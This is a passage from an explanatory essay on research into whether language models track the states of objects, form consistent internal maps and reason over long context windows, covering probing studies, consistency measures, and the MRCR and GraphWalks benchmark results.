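To decide between H1 and H2, they trained linear probes on the activations at "the", the last word of "Box 1 contains the". Global probes predicted which box, if any, held each of 100 possible objects. Local probes predicted only whether each object was in the box in question. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes in CodeLlama-13B scored below 0.3 (guessing gives about 0.12), while the local probes scored close to 0.9 (guessing, about 0.5). Probes that predicted whether an object had been mentioned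 at all also did well. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the local probes work, because most objects in a text are not in the box in question, so predicting that an object is absent is usually correct. The probes detected 63 percent of the objects that were in the box, and 57 percent of the objects they placed there belonged there. The low global score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the other boxes no longer matter by the last word of the question. Tang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by also probing the full stop after the last operation, before the question begins, where the results were poorer than at "the".

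For H3 and H4, Tang and colleagues trained probes to read what the box had contained at earlier points in the text. If the model applied the changes in order, the earlier contents should become readable in earlier layers than the final contents, but this did not happen in either model. They conclude that the models keep no running record and gather the relevant facts in parallel once the question names a box.

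### One box from start to finish

The table follows a short text through the mechanism that they describe.

| Text | What the model adds at these words |
|---|---|
| The peach is in Box 1, the jar is in Box 2. | At "1", the peach's place in the order; at "2", the jar's place |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | At "1", the watch's place in the order |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. | At "peach", a tag that marks it as removed |
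| Box 1 contains | At "1", the places collected from earlier mentions of Box 1 |
| the | Higher scores for "peach" and "watch", with "peach" held back by its tag, so the answer is "watch" |

Before the question, no token encodes that Box 1 contains only a watch. The model handles an object put into a box much as it handles one in the original list. It uses partly different heads for the early steps but passes the object's place along in the same form. A move seems to combine a removal from one box with an addition to the other. The table combines results from separate texts, each with one operation. It is missing one link because Tang and colleagues could not find the heads that carry the removal tag's effect to the answer.

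The first evidence for the tag came from the scores the model gives to possible next words. Adding a "Remove" sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text but hardly raised the removed object's score, so that object fell behind the others. This also happened, though more weakly, when the sentence removed the object from a box the question did not ask about. The tag therefore apparently attaches to the object regardless of which box it is in. In the standard test this never causes an error, because each object appears in only one box.

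Probes could detect the object's removal at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing this information at the object's name, in the early layers, made the model name the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number did not, although the information there was easier to detect and identified the box.

A tag that ignores the box should cause predictable mistakes. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations that the standard test doesn't cover. The last two columns show how often each model wrongly left out the object.

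| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that does not hold the object | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two objects with the same name | There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Object removed and put back elsewhere | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

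In the first two situations, erasing the tag brought the missing object back in 59 to 74 percent of the failed cases, so the tag caused many of these errors. The first situation is a slightly unfair test, since a human reader might also take "Box 0" for a slip and assume that the hat is gone. The third is the most informative because a model that ignored the order of events would fail it, and the larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, almost never did. It must have some way of letting a later "put" override an earlier "remove", even if it does so only when the question comes.

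Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion with a different operation and four other models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the text then says to swap the items of Box R and Box S. A model that keeps a running record would now store the sock with Box R. A model could instead leave the original pairs as they are and redirect the lookup, so that a question about Box R leads to the item first placed in Box S.

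Their interventions support redirection. The sock's influence on the answer ran directly from its original mention to the end of the question, without passing through the later mentions of the boxes. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough for 89 percent accuracy. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern of one group of these heads with the pattern from a text that called for a different box, the model's preference moved towards the object in that box. The result also held with more boxes and a second, irrelevant swap.

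### Models that do combine changes

Transformers can learn to do more than this. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models on sequences of 100 instructions for rearranging three or five objects. The models had to output the current order of the objects after every instruction.

Some of the models learned to combine the instructions in growing blocks. The first layer combines each instruction with the one before it, the second combines those pairs into fours, and the third combines the fours into eights. If a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on are the instructions, position t in layer l holds

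h(t, l) = a(t − 2^l + 1) ··· a(t),

the joint effect of the last 2^l instructions. Seven layers are therefore enough for 100 instructions. The method works because the grouping makes no difference to the result: (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃) is the same rearrangement as a₀a₁a₂a₃.

Other models first computed whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then worked out which remaining order was correct by processing the instructions in blocks. These models usually did worse on sequences longer than those in training. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. Li, Guo and Andreas found no model that applied the instructions one at a time, but in the later layers each position encoded the current order of the objects. In this artificial setting, the models met the second condition.

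Training is probably one of several causes of the difference from the boxes results. These models had to give the complete state after every instruction, so keeping a running record reduced their errors at every step. A running record also reduced Othello-GPT's errors at every step, but it rarely does so for a model trained on ordinary prose. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) also concludes that transformers need frequent information about the state to learn this kind of tracking. In its experiments, a small Qwen3 model was trained further on Python sessions that shuffle values, with the state shown at intervals ranging from every command to every fourth command.

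Whether a model needs to track the situation also depends on the kind of change. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes problems where each change gives the new value outright from harder ones where the new value depends on the old one. "Move the apple to Box 1" gives the apple's new location, so a model can ignore everything that happened to the apple before. To know which objects are swapped by "Exchange the first and third objects", the model needs the result of all the earlier exchanges. Tang and colleagues likewise suspect that their models had little need for a running record because the operations named the objects.

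Whether the text names the objects that move cannot be the whole explanation, because the swap in Oh and Demberg's texts does not name them and their models still worked out the answer only when the question came. But a single swap requires redirecting a lookup only once, which is easy. After ten swaps in a row, a model would have to follow a chain of redirections, so combining them in advance would help much more. Kim and Schuster's results fit this, since GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly when several operations moved contents without naming them. It is still unknown whether a model trained on ordinary text ever switches to combining changes in blocks, and Li, Guo and Andreas leave open how their findings apply to situations described in natural language.

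### Where a running record could still hide

These probes could still miss a running record. The record might be spread over many tokens, with the current contents of Box 1 stored at the latest mention of Box 1 and those of Box 2 stored elsewhere. Or it might be encoded non-linearly, as the disc colours were in Othello-GPT.

Tang and colleagues tested part of this objection. They trained probes to predict what a box contained at each operation, reading from the box number, a natural place for a record of that box. In CodeLlama, the probes detected 29 percent of the objects in the box, and only 13 percent of the objects they predicted were actually there. In Llama-3.1-70B, these figures were 51 and 15 percent. Removal tags did not accumulate either. At a box number, the probes could predict the status of the object in the same phrase, but they did little better than chance across all the objects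 mentioned so far.

Tang and colleagues' probes for box contents read only the last layer, where a network's activations mostly serve to predict the next word. A record of a box's contents could exist in the middle layers without these probes detecting it, since in Llama-3-70B the tags for characters and objects were at the drink words in layers 33 to 38 out of 80. The probes were also all linear, and none combined several tokens.

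Liu's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B partly fill the second gap. A non-linear probe at the end of each sentence, combined with learned rules for how locations change between sentences, still gave the right location for only 51.5 percent of objects. So non-linear encoding alone doesn't seem to explain why probes fail to find the record at those tokens. Liu's more elaborate decoder combined many tokens, but it could track the objects itself. Any probe strong enough to read a record scattered over a whole text has the same problem.

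An experimenter can test for a hidden record without knowing how to read it, because copying all the activations at a token also copies whatever they encode. If the model had linked the sock to Box R while reading the sentence about the swap, the sock's influence on the answer should have passed through the activations at that sentence. Oh and Demberg found that it did not, which is the best evidence so far against a hidden record. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a record with copies at several tokens could survive a change to one of them, and their texts are only a few sentences long.

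It is also uncertain how far these results apply to models that are good at the task. Tang and colleagues ran their probes without worked examples in the prompt. Under that condition, Llama-3.1-70B gave the exact contents of a box only 28.8 percent of the time after one change to it. With two worked examples, it was right 91.3 percent of the time after one change and 57.3 percent after seven. Examples may also alter the mechanism. In CodeLlama, a removal normally affected boxes near the one it named more than distant ones, but this pattern largely disappeared when the prompt included examples. Oh and Demberg's results are less open to this doubt because Gemma-2-9B always ranked the right object first among the candidates. Still, the largest model in either study is Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 release far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

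## Whether the representation is consistent, and whether the model uses it

The third condition for an internal model of a text is that the encoded facts are consistent. Suppose Mara's key goes straight from the box to the drawer in one story, and from the box to a shelf and then to the drawer in another. Both stories end with the key in the drawer and the box empty, so the same things can happen to the objects next. A model that represents both endings as the same situation should treat them alike.

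### Two histories that end in the same state

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measurement. It applies to any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, two states of such a system are the same if and only if they allow the same continuations.

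That continuation may be long, so checking only the next move can be misleading. In one of their examples, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

A version with two columns of two discs each is small enough to check by hand. A game is a list of column numbers.

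The compression measure tests whether a model treats histories that lead to the same state as equivalent. The histories "1, 2" and "2, 1" both leave one disc in each column, so after either one the game can end with "1, 2" or "2, 1". If a model allows the ending "1, 2" after the first history but not after the second, it fails on this pair. The score is the share of pairs the model passes.

The distinction measure tests whether a model tells different states apart. After "1, 2" each column has one free space, but after "1, 1" the first column is full. The shortest continuations that are legal only after "1, 2" are "1" and "2, 1". Suppose a model correctly rules out "1" after "1, 1" but allows "2, 1", even though the first column is still full. It has found one of the two differences, so its recall is 50 percent. The difference it found is real, so its precision is 100 percent. The random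 program allows every move in every state, so it finds no differences and its recall is zero.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on directions through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training example consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and one on random walks.

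The researchers also forced detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's turn with another random legal turn that still left a route to the destination. The results are in percent.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes, altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
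| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction, precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Distinction, recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 1 percent chance of a detour | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 10 percent chance | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid routes, 75 percent chance | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The first two networks had learned to find routes, and 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. But a single wrong turn often made the networks fail.

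Their scores on the new measures are harder to interpret. A network trained only on shortest routes learns to avoid legal turns that lead away from the destination, and the distinction measure counts this as failing to represent the street. Detours also produce histories unlike any in its training data.

This objection doesn't apply to the random-walk network, which still failed the compression test half the time. It scored 100 percent when the researchers compared only the next turn, so its failures appeared only several turns ahead. A probe could read the right intersection from the network's activations 99 percent of the time, yet the turns the network allowed later depended on the route it had taken there. This inconsistency had little effect in practice, since 97 percent of the network's routes were still valid when each turn had a 50 percent chance of being replaced.

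The researchers also drew the street map implied by 6,400 of this network's routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

Training data also matters. An Othello-GPT model trained on random legal games scored 98 percent on compression, while one trained on championship games scored zero.

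The same study tested existing language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seatings that the statements so far allow, much like the information state in Li, Nye and Andreas's work. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements allowed only one seating. But its compression score was only 21 percent, and the other seven models scored between 8 and 53 percent. When two sets of statements allowed the same seatings, the models often treated a further statement as possible after one set but not after the other.

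This result is weaker than it looks because GPT-4's score could come from ordinary reasoning errors, which are more likely when several seatings are still open. A model failed on a state if it gave different verdicts on any one of five further statements. Even a model that represented every state correctly would score only about 23 percent if it got 15 percent of its verdicts wrong at random.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

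A later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examines how networks learn a new task from limited data. A network whose activations encode the true state of a system should easily learn other quantities that depend on that state.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planetary positions from ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

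The force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems and found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

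The strange formulas are not strong evidence, since a formula search on poor predictions is bound to return something strange. More importantly, near-perfect prediction did not help the network learn about forces. It may not have needed them, because the simulation left out the pull between planets. Each planet therefore repeats the same ellipse, and geometry is enough to predict where it goes next. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) makes a similar distinction between Kepler's geometric fits and Newton's laws, and describes the reason for the failure as still unclear.

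A network may keep only the distinctions that help it predict what comes next. When Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello networks to output the whole board, the networks often produced boards that had errors but allowed exactly the right set of next moves. A language model could similarly represent two situations in a novel in the same way if they differ only in ways that rarely affect the next few words.

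Consistency also depended on the type of network. In a simpler task, a marker moved along a line of five positions, and the researchers tested whether networks treated sequences of moves alike when they ended at the same position. The transformer scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Networks that carry a running state from one token to the next scored between 0.57 and 0.78.

### A map learned from the prompt

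These networks learned about streets and planets during training, but a reader of a new novel or contract has to learn the situation from the text itself. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, created a simple version of this problem for language models. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a four-by-four grid, then made a list by repeatedly stepping from one word to a random neighbour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only this list.

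As the list grew, the model's activations for the words rearranged themselves to match the grid. Plotted in two dimensions, the average activations for the sixteen words formed a recognisable, slightly uneven grid. Park and colleagues measured the change with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A(i, j) ‖h(i) − h(j)‖².

Here h(i) is the average activation vector for word i, and A(i, j) is one if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and zero otherwise. The energy falls as the vectors for neighbouring words move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a legal next word.

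Words with a strong existing order were harder to rearrange. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the two main directions of variation in the activations kept the normal week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the scrambled order in its predictions.

A model could also name legal next words by finding an earlier mention of the current word and copying its neighbour. Park and colleagues estimated how accurate this would be by treating each word in the list as a random draw. By their formula, copying would reach about 87 percent accuracy on a 25-word grid with a list of 50 words. The model's accuracy followed a different curve, rising slowly at first and then steeply, and the steep rise started later for larger grids.

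This does not rule out more complicated copying. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) considers induction heads, which are attention heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. If these heads mix information about a word's neighbours into its activations, the vectors for neighbouring words could move closer together even if the model has no map that it can use for anything else.

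### Whether the model can use the map

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert if it is readable but does not.

The first experiment changed only where the list of words appeared. When the list was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it, four open models reliably chose legal next words. When the list was in the user's message and the reply began a few formatting tokens later, the models struggled. Their activations matched the hidden grid about equally well in both cases.

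A second task required the models to use the grid for something new. After the list, the prompt gave example pairs that followed a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. The open models reached about 40 percent on the four-by-four grid and generally did worse on the larger one. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75 percent on the smaller grid, so they could learn the rule. The activations for words in the example pairs also matched the grid less well than those for the same words in the list, so the map had not fully carried over to the examples.

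GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models almost always succeeded when they had the coordinates. These models are from 2025 and are well behind the leading models of late 2026. It is unknown whether their activations encoded the grid.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved performance on this task without further training by first showing the model up to 32 solved problems, each with its own list of words and its own arrangement. Accuracy improved in all nine models they tested, and it improved even when the solved problems used a differently shaped grid. An earlier attempt by Lepori and colleagues had failed, but it used only three solved problems, all with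 the same words in the same places.

In Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, probes could tell which words were neighbours about equally well with and without the solved problems, so the solved problems did not make the map more accurate. But they changed which directions in the activations encoded the map, and a probe trained with solved problems therefore failed without them. With solved problems, attention at the last token of the prompt also shifted from the example pairs towards the list of words.

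To test whether the models used the map, the researchers erased the directions that encoded it and, for comparison, erased the same number of unrelated directions. The extra damage from erasing the map was greater when the prompt included solved problems, which is causal evidence that the models relied on the map more in that case. This greater reliance does not explain the whole improvement, because the solved problems also taught the models shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely answers.

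### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar gap in short stories that contradict themselves. Unlike a grid of words, these stories have a plot and characters. In one, Mary is a vegetarian who later orders a cheeseburger. A matching version changes an earlier passage to remove the conflict but keeps the sentence about the order. The study used 25 such pairs, 18 from research on human readers and seven written with the help of Anthropic's model Claude.

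The researchers trained linear probes to tell the two versions apart, reading from the end of either the critical sentence or the story. They also checked whether the models gave the critical sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version, and asked the models directly how coherent each story was. The table shows the percentage of correct classifications. The last two models listed write out reasoning before they answer.

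| Model | Probe at critical sentence | Probe at end of story | Probability of critical sentence | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 66.7 | 88.0 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2 | 81.7 | 88.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 70.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85.0 | 60.0 | 84.5 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.2 | 62.5 | 77.2 | 73.7 |

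On a coherence scale from 1 to 7, Llama 3.1 70B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.47 and the incoherent ones 4.61. Qwen2.5 7B gave them nearly equal averages, 6.63 and 6.61, which is hard to reconcile with its 72 percent in the table. Having models write out their reasoning did not reliably help. Qwen3 8B, for example, described it as odd that a character who goes for walks also does other workouts.

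At the critical sentence, the probes were right 87 percent of the time on average, compared with 67 percent for the models' answers. This comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled stories and chose where in the story to apply them. At the end of the story, where the model has to answer, the probes averaged 70 percent. Most of the gap therefore comes from the drop in the probes' accuracy between the critical sentence and the end, where they were only 3 percentage points more accurate than the models' answers.

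De Langis and colleagues point out that the early signal the probes detected may reflect an unexpected sentence rather than a contradiction, and surprising events are often coherent. The models were more sensitive to events that clash with their setting, such as wearing old jeans to a formal restaurant, than to behaviour that clashes with a character's established traits. This could mean they rely more on general knowledge than on what the story has said about a person. The human data can't show whether people differ from the models in this respect, because the researchers compared only overall reading times for the two kinds of story, not how much each kind of contradiction slowed readers.

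### Why encoding and use come apart

These gaps could mean that a model stores separate facts about the text, which sometimes conflict, rather than a unified representation. Alternatively, the model could have a unified representation but not use it when answering.

If a model encodes the information but fails to use it, a change that leaves the encoding as it was should be able to improve the answers. Matsutani and colleagues got this result by adding solved problems. Instruction training had a comparable effect on the OLMo 2 models in Drożdż and Heilbron's story test, where it improved only their written answers. In the smallest model, accuracy on the two-choice test fell from 88.5 to 78.0 percent. Neither result shows that the representation was complete, since a reader of a novel has to keep far more consistent than a map of sixteen words or the location of one object.

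The random-walk network is the best evidence for the lack of a unified representation. Predicting legal turns was the task it had learned, so it is hard to argue that it had a consistent map but failed to use it. However, it was trained only on directions, and a language model trained on varied text might behave differently.

The Mary results fit a third possibility, which follows from the lookup mechanisms found in short texts. While processing Mary's order, a model can attend to the earlier word "vegetarian" because it helps predict what she will eat. That would make "cheeseburger" surprising and leave a trace in the model's activations at that sentence. A request to rate the whole story mentions neither Mary's diet nor her order, so it gives attention heads little to match against. The model would then miss the contradiction because it would not compare the two facts, even though both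 would still be available.

If this is right, the same models should do much better when asked whether Mary's order fits what the story said about her. De Langis and colleagues did not ask such questions or intervene on the activations. Copying the activations at the critical sentence from the incoherent version of the story into the coherent one would show whether a model's rating depends on the trace the probes detected.

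## How much of a long context window a model can reason over

Most of the experiments on activations used texts of a few sentences, while a novel can exceed 100,000 words. To handle a text of that size, a model must accept the whole text as input, find a given passage in it, and combine facts from many passages into an answer that no single passage contains.

Fitting a long text into a model's context window is no longer much of an obstacle. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* announced a context window of a million tokens in April 2025, up from 128,000. A million tokens is more than eight copies of the codebase of React, a widely used library for building web pages. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the window shrank to 256,000 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then returned to a million in GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists a million-token window for both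 Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

### Finding one passage

Needle tests measure whether a model can find a specific sentence in a long input. In Greg Kamradt's 2023 version, the tester hides a sentence in a long series of essays by the investor Paul Graham and asks the model about it. *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, showed around the same time that models used a passage best when it was near the beginning or end of the input. *RULER*, by Hsieh and colleagues (2024), added harder tasks, such as following a chain of variables or naming the most common words in a long list of random nouns. Models that did well on simple needle tests often did worse on these tasks.

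The plain needle test soon became too easy. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions found the needle at every position in inputs of up to a million tokens.

The test is easy partly because the question usually repeats words from the needle, so an attention head can find the passage by matching them. *NoLiMa*, by Modarressi and colleagues (2025), removed this overlap. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model must answer which character has been to Dresden. To do so, it has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 99.3 percent on short inputs but 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens.

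A reader with a situation model would probably place Yuki in Dresden on reading the sentence, and could then answer the question directly. GPT-4o's drop suggests that it often had not stored this conclusion in a form it could retrieve from among thousands of other sentences when asked, though it might have stored the conclusion and failed to use it over such a distance.

### When length alone lowers accuracy

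Du, Tian and colleagues examined this second possibility in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025). They took short problems that models can usually solve and separated the question in each from all the information needed to answer it. They put the information at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between.

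The four kinds of problem were adding three out of fifty listed numbers, school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and short programming tasks. In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to recite the information and the question, and counted a recitation as correct only if every token matched. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 percent.

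Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. In one example, the problem states that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model copied these equations correctly and wrote that x2 equals 100. Three steps later, it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and so could not determine x3.

The researchers then blocked attention to the filler, so the model could attend only to the information and the question, as in the short version. The only difference was that the two were further apart. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

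| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap of 30,000 tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, gap of 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

The distance between the information and the question explains only part of the loss. When Du and colleagues put the 30,000 spaces before the problem, so that the information and the question were next to each other, accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral. "Length alone" therefore covers at least two effects: that of a gap the model cannot attend to, and that of visible but unneeded filler. They relate the losses to earlier findings that training biases models towards certain positions in the text.

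"Perfect retrieval" also slightly overstates the result. The recitation took place in a separate run, and copying a passage is easier than picking out three numbers while solving a problem, because each copied word helps the model find the next. The recitation shows that the model could retrieve the information, but not that it did so when it answered. Blocking attention to the filler only partly answers this objection, because the model still had to find the right numbers among the fifty.

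Larger models' scores fell much less. With 30,000 spaces between the two parts, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 3.1 on programming, 1 on the exam questions and none on the addition problems. Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics. The exception was Anthropic's Claude, whose score on the exam questions fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so Claude had probably stopped answering in the expected form rather than lost the ability to reason. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the effect may be even smaller in the leading models of late 2026.

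A wrong answer about chapter two of a long text is hard to interpret, because the model may have represented the events correctly but failed to use them 100,000 tokens later. In that case, shortening the input can correct the answer. When Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the relevant text and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt, its accuracy on math problems with 26,250 tokens of filler rose from 35.5 to 66.7 percent.

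### The third poem about tapirs

OpenAI introduced a harder retrieval test, MRCR (multi-round coreference), with GPT-4.1. The model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing. Several of the requests are identical, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them.

Suppose a user asks, in order, for a poem about tapirs, a short story about tapirs, a poem about frogs, a second poem about tapirs, a blog post about rocks and a third poem about tapirs. The user then asks the model to return the third poem about tapirs. Matching the word "tapirs" finds four pieces, and matching "poem" as well leaves three, so the model has to use their order to pick the right one. The eight-needle version has eight identical requests, so a model that found all eight replies and chose at random would be right one time in eight.

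Scores on MRCR v2, the second version of the test, rose quickly. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* compared three models with the same nominal window size, using eight needles in inputs at or near a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent on inputs of 512,000 to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent over the same two ranges. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's lasting problems.

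Losing track of passages in the middle of a long input is therefore no longer a likely explanation for the best model's mistakes. The model can also retain the order of events, or at least recover it. In the models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, much of the information about order disappeared when a list stretched over 10,000 tokens. Astra told eight identical requests apart in inputs up to a hundred times longer. It may have done so in its activations, but OpenAI reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort, so Astra may instead have listed and counted the requests in its written reasoning.

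Near-perfect retrieval on MRCR is weak evidence of an internal model of the text, because the correct answer is a copy of something in the input. The poems in the input do not describe a common situation, no later passage changes what an earlier one established, and the model never has to infer anything unstated. A model that stored every word but represented nothing about what the words describe would get the same score.

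MRCR tests access to exact wording, or the surface code in Kintsch's terms. A good situation model does not help much with this task, and a high score does not require one. Someone who had read the whole conversation attentively, for example, would remember that it included several poems about tapirs but could hardly recite the third.

Failing a retrieval test would be more informative than passing it. A model that confuses the third request with the fourth could hardly keep the order of events in a novel straight, whether it looked events up on demand or kept a running record. A high score removes this reason for doubt, but it is not positive evidence of an internal model.

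### Searching a graph

OpenAI released a second test with GPT-4.1, GraphWalks, which requires more than finding passages. It fills the window with a directed graph, a list of one-way links between nodes that have random strings of digits and letters as names. With shortened names, a small graph might read:

c4 → e1, a7 → b2, d9 → f3, b2 → d9, a7 → c4, e1 → a7, b2 → e1

One kind of question asks for a node's parents, the nodes that link to it. The parents of e1 are c4 and b2, and a model can find them by looking for every link that ends in e1. The other kind asks for a breadth-first search, which moves outwards from a starting node one step at a time. From a7, the first step reaches b2 and c4. The second step reaches d9 and e1, the nodes at depth two, neither of which is linked directly from a7 in the list.

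OpenAI explains that a person could in theory solve MRCR in one read-through by keeping count of the poems, but could not solve the graph search that way. In the example, the first link, c4 → e1, matters only because of the link a7 → c4, which comes four links later. Someone reading the list once would have to remember every link in case it mattered later.

Scores on GraphWalks use a measure called F1, which combines precision P, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall R, the share of the right nodes that it found:

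F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a model answers "d9 and f3" in the example, half of the nodes it lists are correct and it has found half of the correct nodes, so its F1 is 50 percent. Because partly correct answers earn credit, a score of 80 does not mean that the model solved 80 percent of the problems completely.

In April 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 61.7 percent on searches in inputs below 128,000 tokens and 19.0 percent on searches in longer inputs. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports much higher figures.

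| Task and input size | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Search, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Search, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

The comparison between companies is not quite fair, because GPT-5.5's figures come from OpenAI, and Anthropic corrected two ambiguities in the benchmark when testing its own models. Anthropic gave full marks for an empty answer when no node was at the requested depth, and it reworded the question to ask for nodes at exactly that depth rather than up to it.

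Developers have since moved away from the test. Anthropic left it out of the long-context section of its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 and instead reported ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 did the same. OpenAI's long-context results for GPT-6 Astra include only MRCR. Models may well have improved at graph search since June, but these results do not measure it.

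The first and third rows of the table show the difference between retrieving links and combining them. At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 found parents almost without error. It missed one node in each of four runs, always in the same problem, and none in the fifth. But it scored only 91.1 percent on searches in inputs of the same size. The model could find links reliably, at least when the question named the node, but it lost accuracy when it had to use the results of one lookup in the next, and perhaps when it had to list more nodes.

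This makes the search stronger evidence than MRCR that a model builds something like an internal model of the text. The names are random and the answer appears nowhere in the input, so a model can't find it by recalling training texts or associating words. Missing one early link can remove a whole branch of the search, so a high score requires getting many facts right together. The task also resembles real work with structured text, such as when a programmer follows calls from file to file to find out what a change to one function could break.

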